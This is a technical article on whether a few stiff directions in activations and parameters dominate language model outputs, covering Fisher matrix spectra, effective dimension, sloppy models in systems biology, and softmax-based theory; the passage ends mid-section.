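# Do a few stiff directions dominate language model behavior? Output sensitivity in activations and parameters

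## What stiff and sloppy directions are, and how they are measured

A model is sloppy when its output responds strongly to changes in a few combinations of its internal quantities and hardly at all to changes in most others. These few combinations are its stiff directions, and the rest are its sloppy directions. The idea comes from biochemical models with dozens of poorly known parameters, but the mathematics applies to anything that turns a list of numbers into a prediction, including a language model. Whether language models are sloppy matters to people who want to change a model's behavior without side effects, and to people who build monitoring tools and need to know how much of the model's internal state to capture.

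### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain step by step in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first looks up a vector for each token. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. For a small model, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about 768 numbers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately.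 After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The parameters are the weights in all these matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the vectors that the model computes from an input, and they differ across inputs, layers and token positions. A step in activation space changes one vector in one run, whereas a step in parameter space changes the model for every input. Sloppiness therefore has to be measured separately in activation space, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in parameter space, which has millions or billions, and the results may differ.

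### The Fisher matrix and its eigenvalues

Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much an output changed. For an original distribution p and a changed distribution q, it is the sum over all tokens y of p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)), measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If a model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, an intervention that shifts the split to 90–10 gives a divergence of about 0.5 nats, while one that shifts it to 50.5–49.5 gives 0.00005 nats.

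Now add a small vector δ to the internal quantities. The divergence has its minimum at δ = 0, so it has no slope there and its leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information matrix. Each entry is the product of the log-probability's derivatives with respect to two of the quantities, averaged over tokens drawn from the model's own prediction. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) derives the formula for parameters, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies it to the parameters of a language model, with the divergence averaged over inputs. For activations, the counterpart is the pullback Fisher matrix G, obtained by carrying the output's Fisher matrix back through the later layers. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and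 controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared G's predictions with the real divergence after small steps, in 99 measurements across 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224, so the formula describes real models well for small steps.

An eigenvector of F is a direction that F only stretches, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretch factor. A Fisher matrix over n quantities has n perpendicular eigenvectors. A small step of length s along one of them changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½λs² nats. Any small step can be split into parts along the eigenvectors, and its KL divergence is the sum of theirs.

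If the Fisher matrix for two quantities has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, a step of 0.1 along the stiff direction changes the output by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 nats, roughly the shift from 50–50 to 90–10. The same step along the sloppy direction changes it by ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 nats. The output change grows with the square of the step length, so a sloppy step has to be 100 times longer to match the stiff one, although the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000. *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* (Waterfall, Casey and colleagues) therefore measures sensitivity by the square root of the eigenvalue. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) draws the points of equal output change as an ellipse, which in this example would be 100 times as long as it is wide.

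The directions don't have to line up with single quantities. Suppose the stiff direction raises both quantities together, and the sloppy direction raises one while lowering the other. Changing either quantity alone by 0.1 then changes the output by about 0.25 nats. Both look important, and someone who tests them one at a time will miss the combination that barely changes the output.

The quadratic formula is only guaranteed to hold for small steps, so a step of length 10 along the sloppy direction may not produce the calculated 0.5 nats. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that because the quadratic term is so small in sloppy directions, higher-order terms limit how far one can go.

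### Fisher matrix, Hessian and the choice of coordinates

Studies of parameters often report the Hessian of the training loss instead of the Fisher matrix. Both matrices average second derivatives of the negative log-probability of the next token, but the Fisher matrix draws that token from the model's own predictions, while the Hessian uses the token that actually occurs in the training text. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) traces the gap between them to a term weighted by the model's prediction errors, which vanishes if the model fits the data perfectly. No language model fits ordinary text perfectly, because the same words can continue in several ways. The two matrices would also agree, averaged over unlimited text, if the predicted probabilities equaled the true ones. When neither condition holds, the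 Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which the Fisher matrix never has.

A third matrix, the "empirical Fisher", uses products of first derivatives, like the Fisher matrix, but evaluates them at the training tokens. Kunstner and colleagues show that it need not capture curvature at all, and note that some papers call it "the Fisher", which can cause confusion.

Eigenvalues also depend on units. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of expressing a rate constant in kilohertz instead of hertz, which changes the eigenvalues but none of the predictions. Polynomial fitting is an extreme case. The problem is very sloppy when the parameters are the ordinary coefficients, but Waterfall and colleagues rewrite the same polynomial in a basis where every eigenvalue is 1. Similarly, Picozzi points out that one can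 apply any invertible linear change to a hidden layer's activation coordinates and compensate for it downstream without changing any output.

Eigenvalues measure output change per unit of length in a particular coordinate system. For activations, the model's native coordinates are a reasonable choice for studying the effect of adding a vector of a given length to the residual stream. Comparing raw eigenvalues between models, or between layers with very different activation sizes, is riskier.

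### Three shapes of spectrum

A model is not sloppy when its eigenvalues are all about the same size, as in fitting a plane to data points. Uneven spectra vary in shape, and whether it makes sense to speak of "a few" stiff directions depends on that shape.

Stiff directions are easiest to identify when a gap separates a few large eigenvalues from the rest, because one can simply count the directions above the gap. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) describes this pattern as typical of the Hessian of a trained neural network, with a few eigenvalues that grow large and the rest near zero.

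The eigenvalues of a sloppy model classically decay geometrically. Each is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so they are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Transtrum and colleagues note that there is no natural cutoff between stiff and sloppy directions, but sensitivity falls so fast that the exact cutoff hardly matters. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, also treat this decay as the signature of sloppy models. They argue that the low-dimensional structure in deep networks comes from the task, since the networks themselves are flexible enough to fit almost anything.

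Under power-law decay, the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1 divided by a power of i, so the eigenvalues drop quickly at first and then more slowly. Picozzi found eigenvalues close to 1/i for the Fisher matrix at the output end of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The fit covers ranks 2 to 80 and uses a standardized version of the unembedding vectors, so it does not show how the eigenvalues decay at earlier layers or in native coordinates.

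The sum of the eigenvalues, or total sensitivity, is proportional to the average effect of a small step in a random direction. The share held by the top directions depends strongly on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the top 10 directions hold 99.9% of the total. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i over 768 directions, the top 10 hold about 41%, the top 100 hold about 72%, and about 370 are needed to reach 90%. A large gap between eigenvalues doesn't guarantee that the directions above it hold nearly all of the total. Ten eigenvalues of 100 hold 99% of the total if the other 758 are each 0.01, but only 57% if the others are each 1.

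### Effective dimension

A hard count of stiff directions needs a cutoff, and near the cutoff it is arbitrary. The usual alternative is the effective dimension, which Maddox and colleagues take from work by the physicist David MacKay in 1992:

N(α) = Σ λ/(λ + α)

The sum runs over all eigenvalues, and α is a positive threshold. An eigenvalue far above α adds almost 1 to the sum, one far below adds almost 0, and one equal to α adds one half. With the eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 from the example above, α = 1 gives an effective dimension of 1.00. Lowering α to 0.0001 gives 1.99, because the sloppy direction now adds almost 1 too.

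The threshold α determines which effects are too small to matter. For steps of length s, ignoring changes below ε nats corresponds to α = 2ε/s², so steps of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01 nats give α = 2. The table shows how strongly the result can depend on α, expressed as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue.

| Spectrum over 768 directions | Share of top 10 | Share of top 100 | N at α = 1/10 | N at α = 1/100 | N at α = 1/1,000 |
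|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each eigenvalue half the previous one | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 41% | 72% | 43 | 216 | 570 |
| Ten at 100, the rest at 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 9.8 | 17 | 79 |

An effective dimension is nearly meaningless without its threshold α. Lowering α tenfold adds about three directions under geometric decay but hundreds under the 1/i law. The effective dimension rises even for the spectrum with a clean gap, because the 758 tiny contributions add up.

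Computing any of this is easy only in small models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, calculate the pullback Fisher matrix exactly for GPT-2 Small, which has 768-dimensional activations. They call this infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations, and use an approximation instead. In parameter space, a model with a billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, which nobody writes out in full. It is still possible to multiply the matrix by a chosen vector, which according to Martens takes a linearized forward pass and an ordinary backward pass. An iterative procedure such as the Lanczos method uses these products to approximate the eigenvalues. Maddox and colleagues compute only the leading eigenvalues because the others are nearly zero and add little. This is fine when the spectrum has a deep gap, but could miss most of the effective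 dimension when the spectrum decays slowly.

### What "dominate" could mean

The claim that a few stiff directions dominate a language model's behavior contains several smaller claims, and they can fail separately.

Sensitivity can be uneven without being concentrated in a few directions. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a sensitivity spectrum for layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, computed from the covariance of gradients, that spans fourteen orders of magnitude. The bottom 512 of the 1,024 directions hold less than 0.01% of the total sensitivity, so small steps along them barely matter. But the top 128 directions, too many to call "a few", hold only 50.1%.

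Stiff directions can differ from one input to the next. The pullback Fisher matrix is defined for one input at one layer and position, so averaging it over inputs can hide these differences. Suppose 100 inputs each have a single stiff direction of equal strength, all perpendicular to one another. Each input's matrix is as sloppy as possible, but the averaged matrix has 100 equally stiff directions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured how many Fisher-selected directions each token's prediction needs to stay within 0.5 nats of its original loss. For 34% of tokens, 8 directions were enough, while 39% needed more than 128. Rare tokens tended to need more. The average therefore describes hardly any actual token, and a small set of directions that works for common words may be useless for the unusual text that people monitoring a model are most likely to care about.

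Finally, stiff directions might not govern the behavior that people care about. KL divergence on the next token treats all changes in probability alike. Swapping one synonym for another can produce as much divergence as turning the first word of a refusal into the first word of an answer, and a direction could be very stiff just because it controls punctuation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) makes a related distinction for its own perturbation tests, where divergence after a single pass measures the immediate shift in the output, not control over behavior across a long text. A small change to one early token may redirect the rest of an answer, while the effect of a large one may disappear by the next sentence.

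## What sloppy-model analysis found in biology

### A signaling model with 48 unknown rates

Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes PC12 cells, a line of rat tumor cells, multiply, while nerve growth factor (NGF) turns them into neurons. Both signals pass through a network of proteins to one called Erk, which is active briefly after EGF and for much longer after NGF. *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (Brown, Hill and colleagues, 2004) models this network with 28 differential equations containing 48 rate parameters. Most of these rates had not been measured precisely, and a rate measured in a test tube may differ from the rate in a living cell.

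Brown and colleagues therefore fitted all the rates together to 68 data points on protein activity over time. Many different sets of rates fitted about equally well, so instead of relying on the best one, they generated over 15,000 sets with a random walk through parameter space, weighted toward good fits, and kept 704 independent ones. They treated the model's answer to a question as a prediction only if all 704 versions gave nearly the same answer, since diverging answers meant that the data were not enough to determine it.

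Some combinations of rates could vary widely without affecting the output, while a few stiff combinations centered on the network's main regulatory steps. Brown and colleagues called this property sloppiness and distinguished it from robustness, which they calculated for one rate at a time.

### The survey of 17 models

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) tested whether other models share this pattern. Its 17 models, including the one by Brown and colleagues, came mostly from the public database BioModels. They describe systems such as circadian rhythms, metabolism and cell signaling, and have from about ten to more than two hundred parameters.

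For each model, they simulated the amount of every molecular species over time at the published parameter values, in nearly all the experimental conditions of the original paper, and used the resulting curves as the data. They scaled each species by its maximum and defined the change in behavior as the squared difference between the curves before and after a parameter change, averaged over time, species and conditions. The second derivatives of this quantity form a Hessian, which equals the Fisher matrix because a model fits its own simulated curves perfectly.

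They took the derivatives with respect to the logarithms of the parameters. A step of a given length is then the same percentage change in any parameter, so a binding constant can be compared with a reaction rate.

All 17 spectra covered many orders of magnitude, and all but one covered more than six. A step along the sloppiest direction therefore generally has to be more than a thousand times as long as one along the stiffest to change the output by the same amount. The eigenvalues were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear cutoff. Few of the directions lined up with a single parameter, and the stiffest ones often mixed many, so one couldn't simply sort the parameters into important and unimportant ones.

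Missing measurements can't explain these spectra, because the simulated data included every species at every moment. The parameter values are less reliable, since most of the original publications had not systematically fitted or measured them. The spectra also describe only small changes around one set of parameter values. For the growth-factor model, though, Gutenkunst and colleagues cited extensive random sampling in which the same unevenness appeared over large parameter changes.

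### Loose parameters, tight predictions

Fitting the growth-factor model to 68 data points left each of its 48 rates with a 95% confidence interval that spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still gave a narrow prediction for how Erk activity rises and falls after EGF when a drug blocks the side branch of the network that runs through the enzyme PI3K. Experiments confirmed some of its predictions about interventions.

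Fitting rules out any set of rates that moves the output away from the data. This removes most of the uncertainty along stiff directions but leaves much of it along sloppy ones, where rates change together and their effects cancel. In a binding reaction, for example, the data may fix the ratio of the forward and reverse rates, which sets the equilibrium, even though both rates could be a hundred times higher or lower. A new prediction will be precise if it depends on the same stiff combinations as the data, but as uncertain as the parameters if it depends on a combination the data left free.

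Gutenkunst and colleagues also calculated how precisely each rate would have to be measured individually to predict Erk activity as tightly as the collective fit did. The prediction involves 24 of the 48 rates, and each would have to be known to within 25%. If 23 were known this well and the last only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless, which is true for about 18 of the 24 rates. In their example, every rate was known better than after the collective fit, but the prediction was far worse, because an error in one rate alone usually has a component along a stiff direction.

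### The hyper-ribbon

Eigenvalues describe small steps from one set of parameters. To describe everything a model can do, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, treat each possible output as a point in space. One of their examples is the total of two quantities that decay at different rates:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

The total's values at three times are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Varying the two rates moves this point across a curved surface called the model manifold. The surface has edges because each exponential vanishes as its rate grows without limit and stays at 1 when its rate falls to zero. An infinite change in either rate therefore moves the output only a finite distance.

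Suppose the rates are 1 and 2, and the observation times are 0.5, 1 and 2. Raising both rates by 40% lowers the total by as much as 0.23. Raising the slower rate by 40% and lowering the faster one by 30%, so that both become 1.4, changes the total by at most 0.03. The two steps are about the same length in the logarithms of the rates, but the second is along a sloppy direction, where the effects of the two changes on the total largely cancel.

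With more exponentials, the manifold has more dimensions, and its widths shrink in a regular way. If we read off the average of a very large number of decaying exponentials at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first reading can be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0.5, the second can be as low as 0.25, when all the rates are equal, or as high as 0.5, when half the exponentials vanish immediately and the other half never decay. That is a range of 0.25. If the second reading is 0.375, the third must lie between 0.281 and 0.344, a range of about 0.06. The largest possible range shrinks by a factor of four with each further reading. Once the first nine are fixed, the tenth can vary by at most 0.000004, however many exponentials there are.

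An ordinary ribbon is much longer than it is wide, and much wider than it is thick. A hyper-ribbon has many dimensions, with each width a roughly fixed fraction of the last. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (2010) reports this pattern for a large class of sloppy models. In an eight-parameter example in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (2009), the width in each direction roughly follows the square root of that direction's eigenvalue.

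The explanation is that the outputs are smooth. A smooth curve that has to pass through several given points has little freedom between them, and each new point removes most of what remains. Transtrum and colleagues compare a sloppy model to a scheme for interpolating between data points. *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018) makes the argument precise by approximating the model's predictions with polynomials and using these to bound the manifold. According to the review by Quinn and colleagues, the bounds are rigorous for least-squares models whose predictions are smooth enough. Adding parameters to such a model can't make the ribbon much thicker.

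In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst and colleagues contrast sloppy models with fitting a plane to data. A plane z = a + bx + cy has three parameters. If we measure z at the four corners of a square, where x and y are each 1 or −1, changing a shifts z equally at all four corners, changing b tilts the plane along x, and changing c tilts it along y. None of these effects can imitate or cancel another, and with measurement errors of size 1, all three eigenvalues are 4. The coefficients can also grow without limit, and the outputs grow with them, so the set of possible outputs has no edges.

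The choice of points matters, though. If the four points lay almost on a line, tilting the plane around that line would barely worsen the fit, so the same model would have a sloppy direction.

### Rescaled parameters

Eigenvalues depend on units and coordinates, so the spectra in the survey might reflect those choices more than the biology. Using logarithms of the rates removes the dependence on units, because changing a unit only adds a constant to the logarithm and leaves the derivatives the same. Gutenkunst and colleagues also tested a version of the growth-factor model in which all concentrations and rate constants were scaled to 1, and its eigenvalues still covered five orders of magnitude. They argue that individual rates are the natural coordinates because both experiments and evolution act on them.

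None of this rules out a less natural change of coordinates that mixes the parameters. Such a change can't affect the widths of the manifold, because they are distances between outputs. But the survey reports eigenvalues, not widths, so its result depends on the choice of logarithmic parameters.

### Sloppy models can still be identifiable

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) argue in *Sloppy models can be identifiable* that sloppiness does not make a model's parameters impossible to determine, as some modelers had concluded, because sloppiness and identifiability are different properties. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would fix its value, and practically identifiable if real data fix it with acceptable confidence. That confidence depends on the absolute size of the eigenvalues, whereas sloppiness depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest.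 An experiment that halves the uncertainty in every direction therefore improves the estimates of all the parameters without changing how sloppy the model is.

Chis, Villaverde and colleagues examined six sloppy models, including the growth-factor network, and found all of them structurally identifiable, at least locally. One was a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. After one ordinary experiment and two designed by an algorithm, the parameters' confidence intervals averaged 4.7%, and the widest was 10.5%. The largest eigenvalue was still about 5,000 times the smallest, according to a later version of the work, *On the relationship between sloppiness and identifiability*.

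Choosing experiments to make a model less sloppy can give less precise parameter estimates than choosing them by another criterion. For a network of six genes, experiments chosen to minimize sloppiness reduced the ratio of the largest to smallest eigenvalue to about 50,000 and the average confidence interval to 22.8%. Experiments chosen to raise the smallest eigenvalue left the ratio at about 1.2 million but gave a narrower average interval of 16.9%.

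Researchers in the sloppy-model tradition have largely accepted the distinction between sloppiness and practical unidentifiability. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) call it incorrect to treat the two terms as synonyms, and note that all four combinations of the two properties occur in science. The objection is not to the measured spectra. It shows that a sloppy direction can still have an effect, which is measurable with enough precise data.

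### Better experiments

Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) argued in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* that parameter uncertainty isn't inherent in the models. They simulated 164,500 possible experiments on the 48-parameter growth-factor model, combining different doses of EGF and NGF with hundredfold increases or decreases in up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter directions to within 10%. An algorithm then repeatedly added whichever experiment helped most, and five experiments together determined all 48 parameters to within 10%.

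The five experiments worked because they complemented one another. Picking experiments at random, or picking those that were most informative on their own, failed to determine all the parameters even with 20 experiments. Part of the reason is how an enzyme's speed depends on its maximum rate and on a constant for how readily it binds its target molecule. When the target is scarce, only the ratio of the two matters, so raising both together is a sloppy direction. When the target is abundant, the enzyme works at its maximum rate and the binding constant no longer matters. Some of the selected experiments raised protein levels enough to reach this second regime, and measurements from both regimes together determine both parameters.

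In *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied that part of the improvement came from having many more effective data points. In his lecture slides *Optimal Experimental Design*, Transtrum (2017) put the increase at about 200 times the original measurements and noted that the eigenvalues still covered five orders of magnitude. He also wrote that the main conclusions of Apgar and colleagues were unchanged. In *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) welcomed the comment and maintained that the parameters are in principle knowable and that their uncertainty depends on the set of experiments.

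Both sides can be right, because the designed experiments made every parameter measurable and the model remained sloppy. The exchange also showed that the stiff and sloppy directions depend on both the model and the set of measurements.

### Sloppy for one measurement, stiff for another

Gutenkunst and colleagues had already written that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model. For the chain of 14 reactions, Chis and colleagues found that the eigenvalues covered about 20 orders of magnitude with 56 measurements of only the first and last components, but only about six with the same number of measurements spread over all 14 components.

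White and colleagues showed how this can affect a model that works well. The growth-factor model uses a standard approximation for enzyme reactions. They replaced the approximation with the underlying reaction steps, which raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70, and used this fuller model in place of the real cell. They chose its parameters so that the approximation should have been accurate to within 10% for every reaction. Then they simulated Apgar and colleagues' five experiments with the fuller model and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

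The simpler model failed to fit the 7,000 data points. Its total squared error, in units of the measurement noise, was never below 96,000, while a good model's would have been about 7,000. Most parameters would still have been fairly well determined, to within about 40%, but the uncertainty of the predictions covered almost the entire possible range. Under the new conditions, about 60 parameter combinations of the fuller model had effects larger than the noise, so the simpler model's 48 parameters couldn't be enough. The details it left out had little effect in the original experiments but a large effect in the new ones.

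This part of the study was a simulation, but White and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in real data on how cells repair DNA after radiation. A six-parameter model fitted the original 19 experiments reasonably well, with an estimated model error of 0.76 times the measurement noise. When they extended the data to 35 experiments, the estimated error rose to 2.0 times the noise.

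### What must hold for a trained network

The weights of a trained network are known exactly, so the dispute about whether one can estimate parameters doesn't apply to language models. But their output might also respond more to some changes than to others. Weights correspond directly to the parameters of a biological model. For activations, one can treat the entries of an activation vector as the parameters and the later layers as the model. The model manifold then corresponds to the set of all next-token distributions that altering that vector could produce.

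The analysis needs a meaningful way to measure the length of a step. Biologists can use logarithms because rates are positive, but weights and activations can be negative or zero. The choice of coordinates therefore needs another justification, which for activations will have to come from how the later layers use them.

The measured outputs also have to cover the behavior of interest. If researchers compute a Fisher matrix from ordinary English text, a direction that matters only for chemistry questions or for Finnish will look sloppy. The experience of White and colleagues suggests that a simplified description of the network that discards the sloppy directions may fail on inputs that differ from those used to build it.

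The analysis also needs enough outputs for small eigenvalues to be informative. One prediction over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives at most 49,999 nonzero eigenvalues, so in a model with a billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues are zero whatever the model has learned. Gutenkunst and colleagues avoided this problem by using complete time courses. Activation vectors with 768 entries are also small enough to avoid it.

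The explanation for hyper-ribbons is harder to apply to language models. It relies on outputs that vary smoothly with something like time, so that a few readings nearly determine the rest. Prompts have no such scale, and inserting the word "not" can reverse what should come next. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect a hyper-ribbon in a language model. If one exists, it must come from the task, the training or the architecture, and researchers will have to find it by measurement, as some have tried to do for networks during training.

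Finally, a direction that is sloppy for small steps has to remain sloppy for the larger steps people take. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation greatly overestimated the uncertainty of one prediction in the growth-factor model, because higher-order terms restricted the sloppy directions. A network's output could also start to change sharply farther along a direction that looks flat at first.

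## Theory: why output should depend unevenly on activations

The way language models turn activations into probabilities gives reasons to expect uneven sensitivity, even though the smoothness argument behind the hyper-ribbon doesn't apply to these models. These reasons can be seen in a formula for the pullback Fisher matrix G.

### From token scores to G

Let x be the final activation and w_y the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token y. The token's score is the dot product w_y·x, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

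ln p(y) = w_y·x − A(x), where A(x) = ln Σ exp(w_y·x)

A small change Δ in x changes each score by w_y·Δ. Wang and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is exactly A(x + Δ) − A(x) − w̄·Δ, where w̄ is the average unembedding row, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The slope of A at x is also w̄, so the first-order terms cancel and the second derivative of A is left:

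KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ, where H = Σ p(y) (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)ᵀ

H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows under the predicted probabilities, so ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of the score changes across tokens, and the divergence is about half that variance. If a step raises every score by the same amount, the variance is zero and the prediction doesn't change. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves the same fact for the scores themselves, whose Fisher matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, maps the vector of all ones to zero.

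Most interventions act on an earlier layer. The Jacobian J lists how fast each entry of the final activation changes with each entry of the earlier one, so a small step δ at the earlier layer moves the final activation by about Jδ. Substituting this for Δ gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

The later layers are nonlinear, but their curvature doesn't affect the divergence at this order, because the divergence has zero slope at δ = 0. The loss on a particular next token usually has a nonzero slope there, so its Hessian includes an extra term for the layers' curvature. Wang and colleagues note that dropping this term leaves G, which is known in optimization as the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. G doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

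Comparing predictions with a measure other than KL divergence would give a different matrix. *Prompt Geometry* (2026), which traces output changes back to the prompt's embeddings, compares the Fisher version with Euclidean and angular versions based on the plain probability vector. Only the Fisher version matches the KL divergence between output distributions. It divides each squared change in probability by the probability itself, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts 50 times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51.

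### A three-token example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and unembedding rows that are perpendicular and of length 1. We can then choose axes so that each coordinate of the final activation is one token's score, and H is simply diag(p) − ppᵀ:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.0900 | −0.0810 | −0.0090 |
| Token 2 | −0.0810 | 0.0819 | −0.0009 |
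| Token 3 | −0.0090 | −0.0009 | 0.0099 |

The matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.167, 0.015 and 0. The stiff direction, roughly (0.73, −0.69, −0.04), raises the first token's score and lowers the second's. The direction with eigenvalue 0.015, roughly (0.38, 0.44, −0.82), raises the first two tokens' scores and lowers the third's. A step in this direction must be about 3.4 times as long as one in the stiff direction to change the output by the same amount. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is (1, 1, 1), which raises all three scores equally and leaves the output unchanged.

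Even with a perfectly regular unembedding matrix and no layers in between, the output depends unevenly on the activation. Moving along the stiff direction changes the relative probability of the two most likely tokens. The third token is so improbable that doubling or halving its probability barely changes the distribution.

### Confident predictions

If all three tokens had probability 1/3, the two nonzero eigenvalues would both be 1/3, and no direction would stand out except the one that has no effect. If the probabilities were 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, the eigenvalues would be about 0.018 and 0.0015. Both are about a tenth of their values in the original example, but their ratio is nearly the same. Greater confidence in the top token therefore makes the output less sensitive overall, while the unevenness comes mostly from how the remaining probability is divided.

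If the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the total sensitivity is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so uncertain predictions contribute far more than confident ones to an average of G over many inputs. The stiff directions of that average will mostly be those that affect the output when predictions are uncertain.

If the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the k-th largest eigenvalue also lies between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest probabilities, for a vocabulary of any size. If the probabilities fall in proportion to 1/rank, the eigenvalues therefore fall in about the same way. Wang and colleagues expect most of the weight of H to lie in a low-dimensional subspace because the model usually gives only a few tokens substantial probability. In Picozzi's spectral measurements, however, the 512 likeliest tokens held only 90% of the probability on average, and they did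 not reach 99% in any context. Such a long tail favors a gradual decline in the eigenvalues over a sharp cutoff after a few directions.

### Correlated unembedding rows

Fifty thousand rows can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, and the rows of related tokens often point in similar directions. Suppose the second and third tokens in the example had identical rows, still perpendicular to the first. No change in the activation could then shift probability between those two tokens. H would have a single nonzero eigenvalue of 0.18, so the correlation between rows would remove one of the two directions and make the other slightly stiffer.

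Picozzi measured how strongly the rows overlap in real models. He took the roughly 64 tokens that contributed most to H in each context, centered their rows on w̄, scaled them to length 1, and computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of their dot products. If the rows were perpendicular, every eigenvalue would be 1. The largest eigenvalue was typically 14, but only two to four exceeded 2. A few directions therefore move clusters of likely tokens together, while most of the others are close to independent.

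He also compared the two sources of unevenness in 14 models from seven families. One predictor of the spectrum used only the sorted token probabilities, and the other weighted each probability by the squared distance of the token's row from w̄. In every family, the probabilities alone gave a better estimate of the effective dimension, while the weighted version gave a better estimate of how steeply the eigenvalues decline. Both predictors used a standardized unembedding matrix, so the comparison provides little information about differences in raw row length. The results suggest that the number of directions above a threshold depends largely on the text being predicted, because the text determines how the probabilities are spread.

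### Layers that stretch and shrink

The Jacobian can strengthen this unevenness or cancel it. Suppose the later layers double any change along the stiff direction of the three-token example and halve any change along the next stiffest. The eigenvalues scale with the squares of these factors, so at the earlier layer they are 0.67 and 0.0036, a ratio of 184 instead of 11.5. If the layers instead halve the first change and double the second, the eigenvalues become 0.042 and 0.058, and the direction that was sloppy at the output becomes slightly stiffer than the other.

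J is a product of one Jacobian per layer, so uneven stretching in each layer can compound. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a correction. Wang and colleagues show that if each correction can change a vector by at most a fraction ρ of its length, one layer can multiply the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue by at most ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))². With ρ = 0.1, this limit is a factor of 1.49 for one layer, about 120 for 12 layers, and about 380,000 for 32 layers.

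These are upper limits, reached only if every layer stretches the directions that later layers stretch and shrinks the ones they shrink. Layers that act on unrelated directions would partly cancel one another. The bound therefore allows extreme sloppiness at early layers but doesn't predict it, and real corrections may also be too large for the bound to apply.

Normalization rescales activations to a standard size before most operations in a transformer, which erases any change in the vector's overall length. Wang and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't accumulate across layers in the usual design, because normalization applies only to the copy that a layer takes as input, and the original vector continues along the residual stream. Only the final normalization, just before the unembedding matrix, has no such bypass. Most sloppy directions should therefore have small but nonzero eigenvalues.

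### Why the eigenvalues need a yardstick

If we change the activation coordinates with an invertible matrix A and undo the change downstream, the outputs stay the same but G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹. The number of nonzero eigenvalues stays the same, but their sizes can change almost arbitrarily. In the three-token example, multiplying the coordinates by 0.41 along the stiff direction and by 0.12 along the next one would make both nonzero eigenvalues equal to 1, so neither direction would be stiffer than the other.

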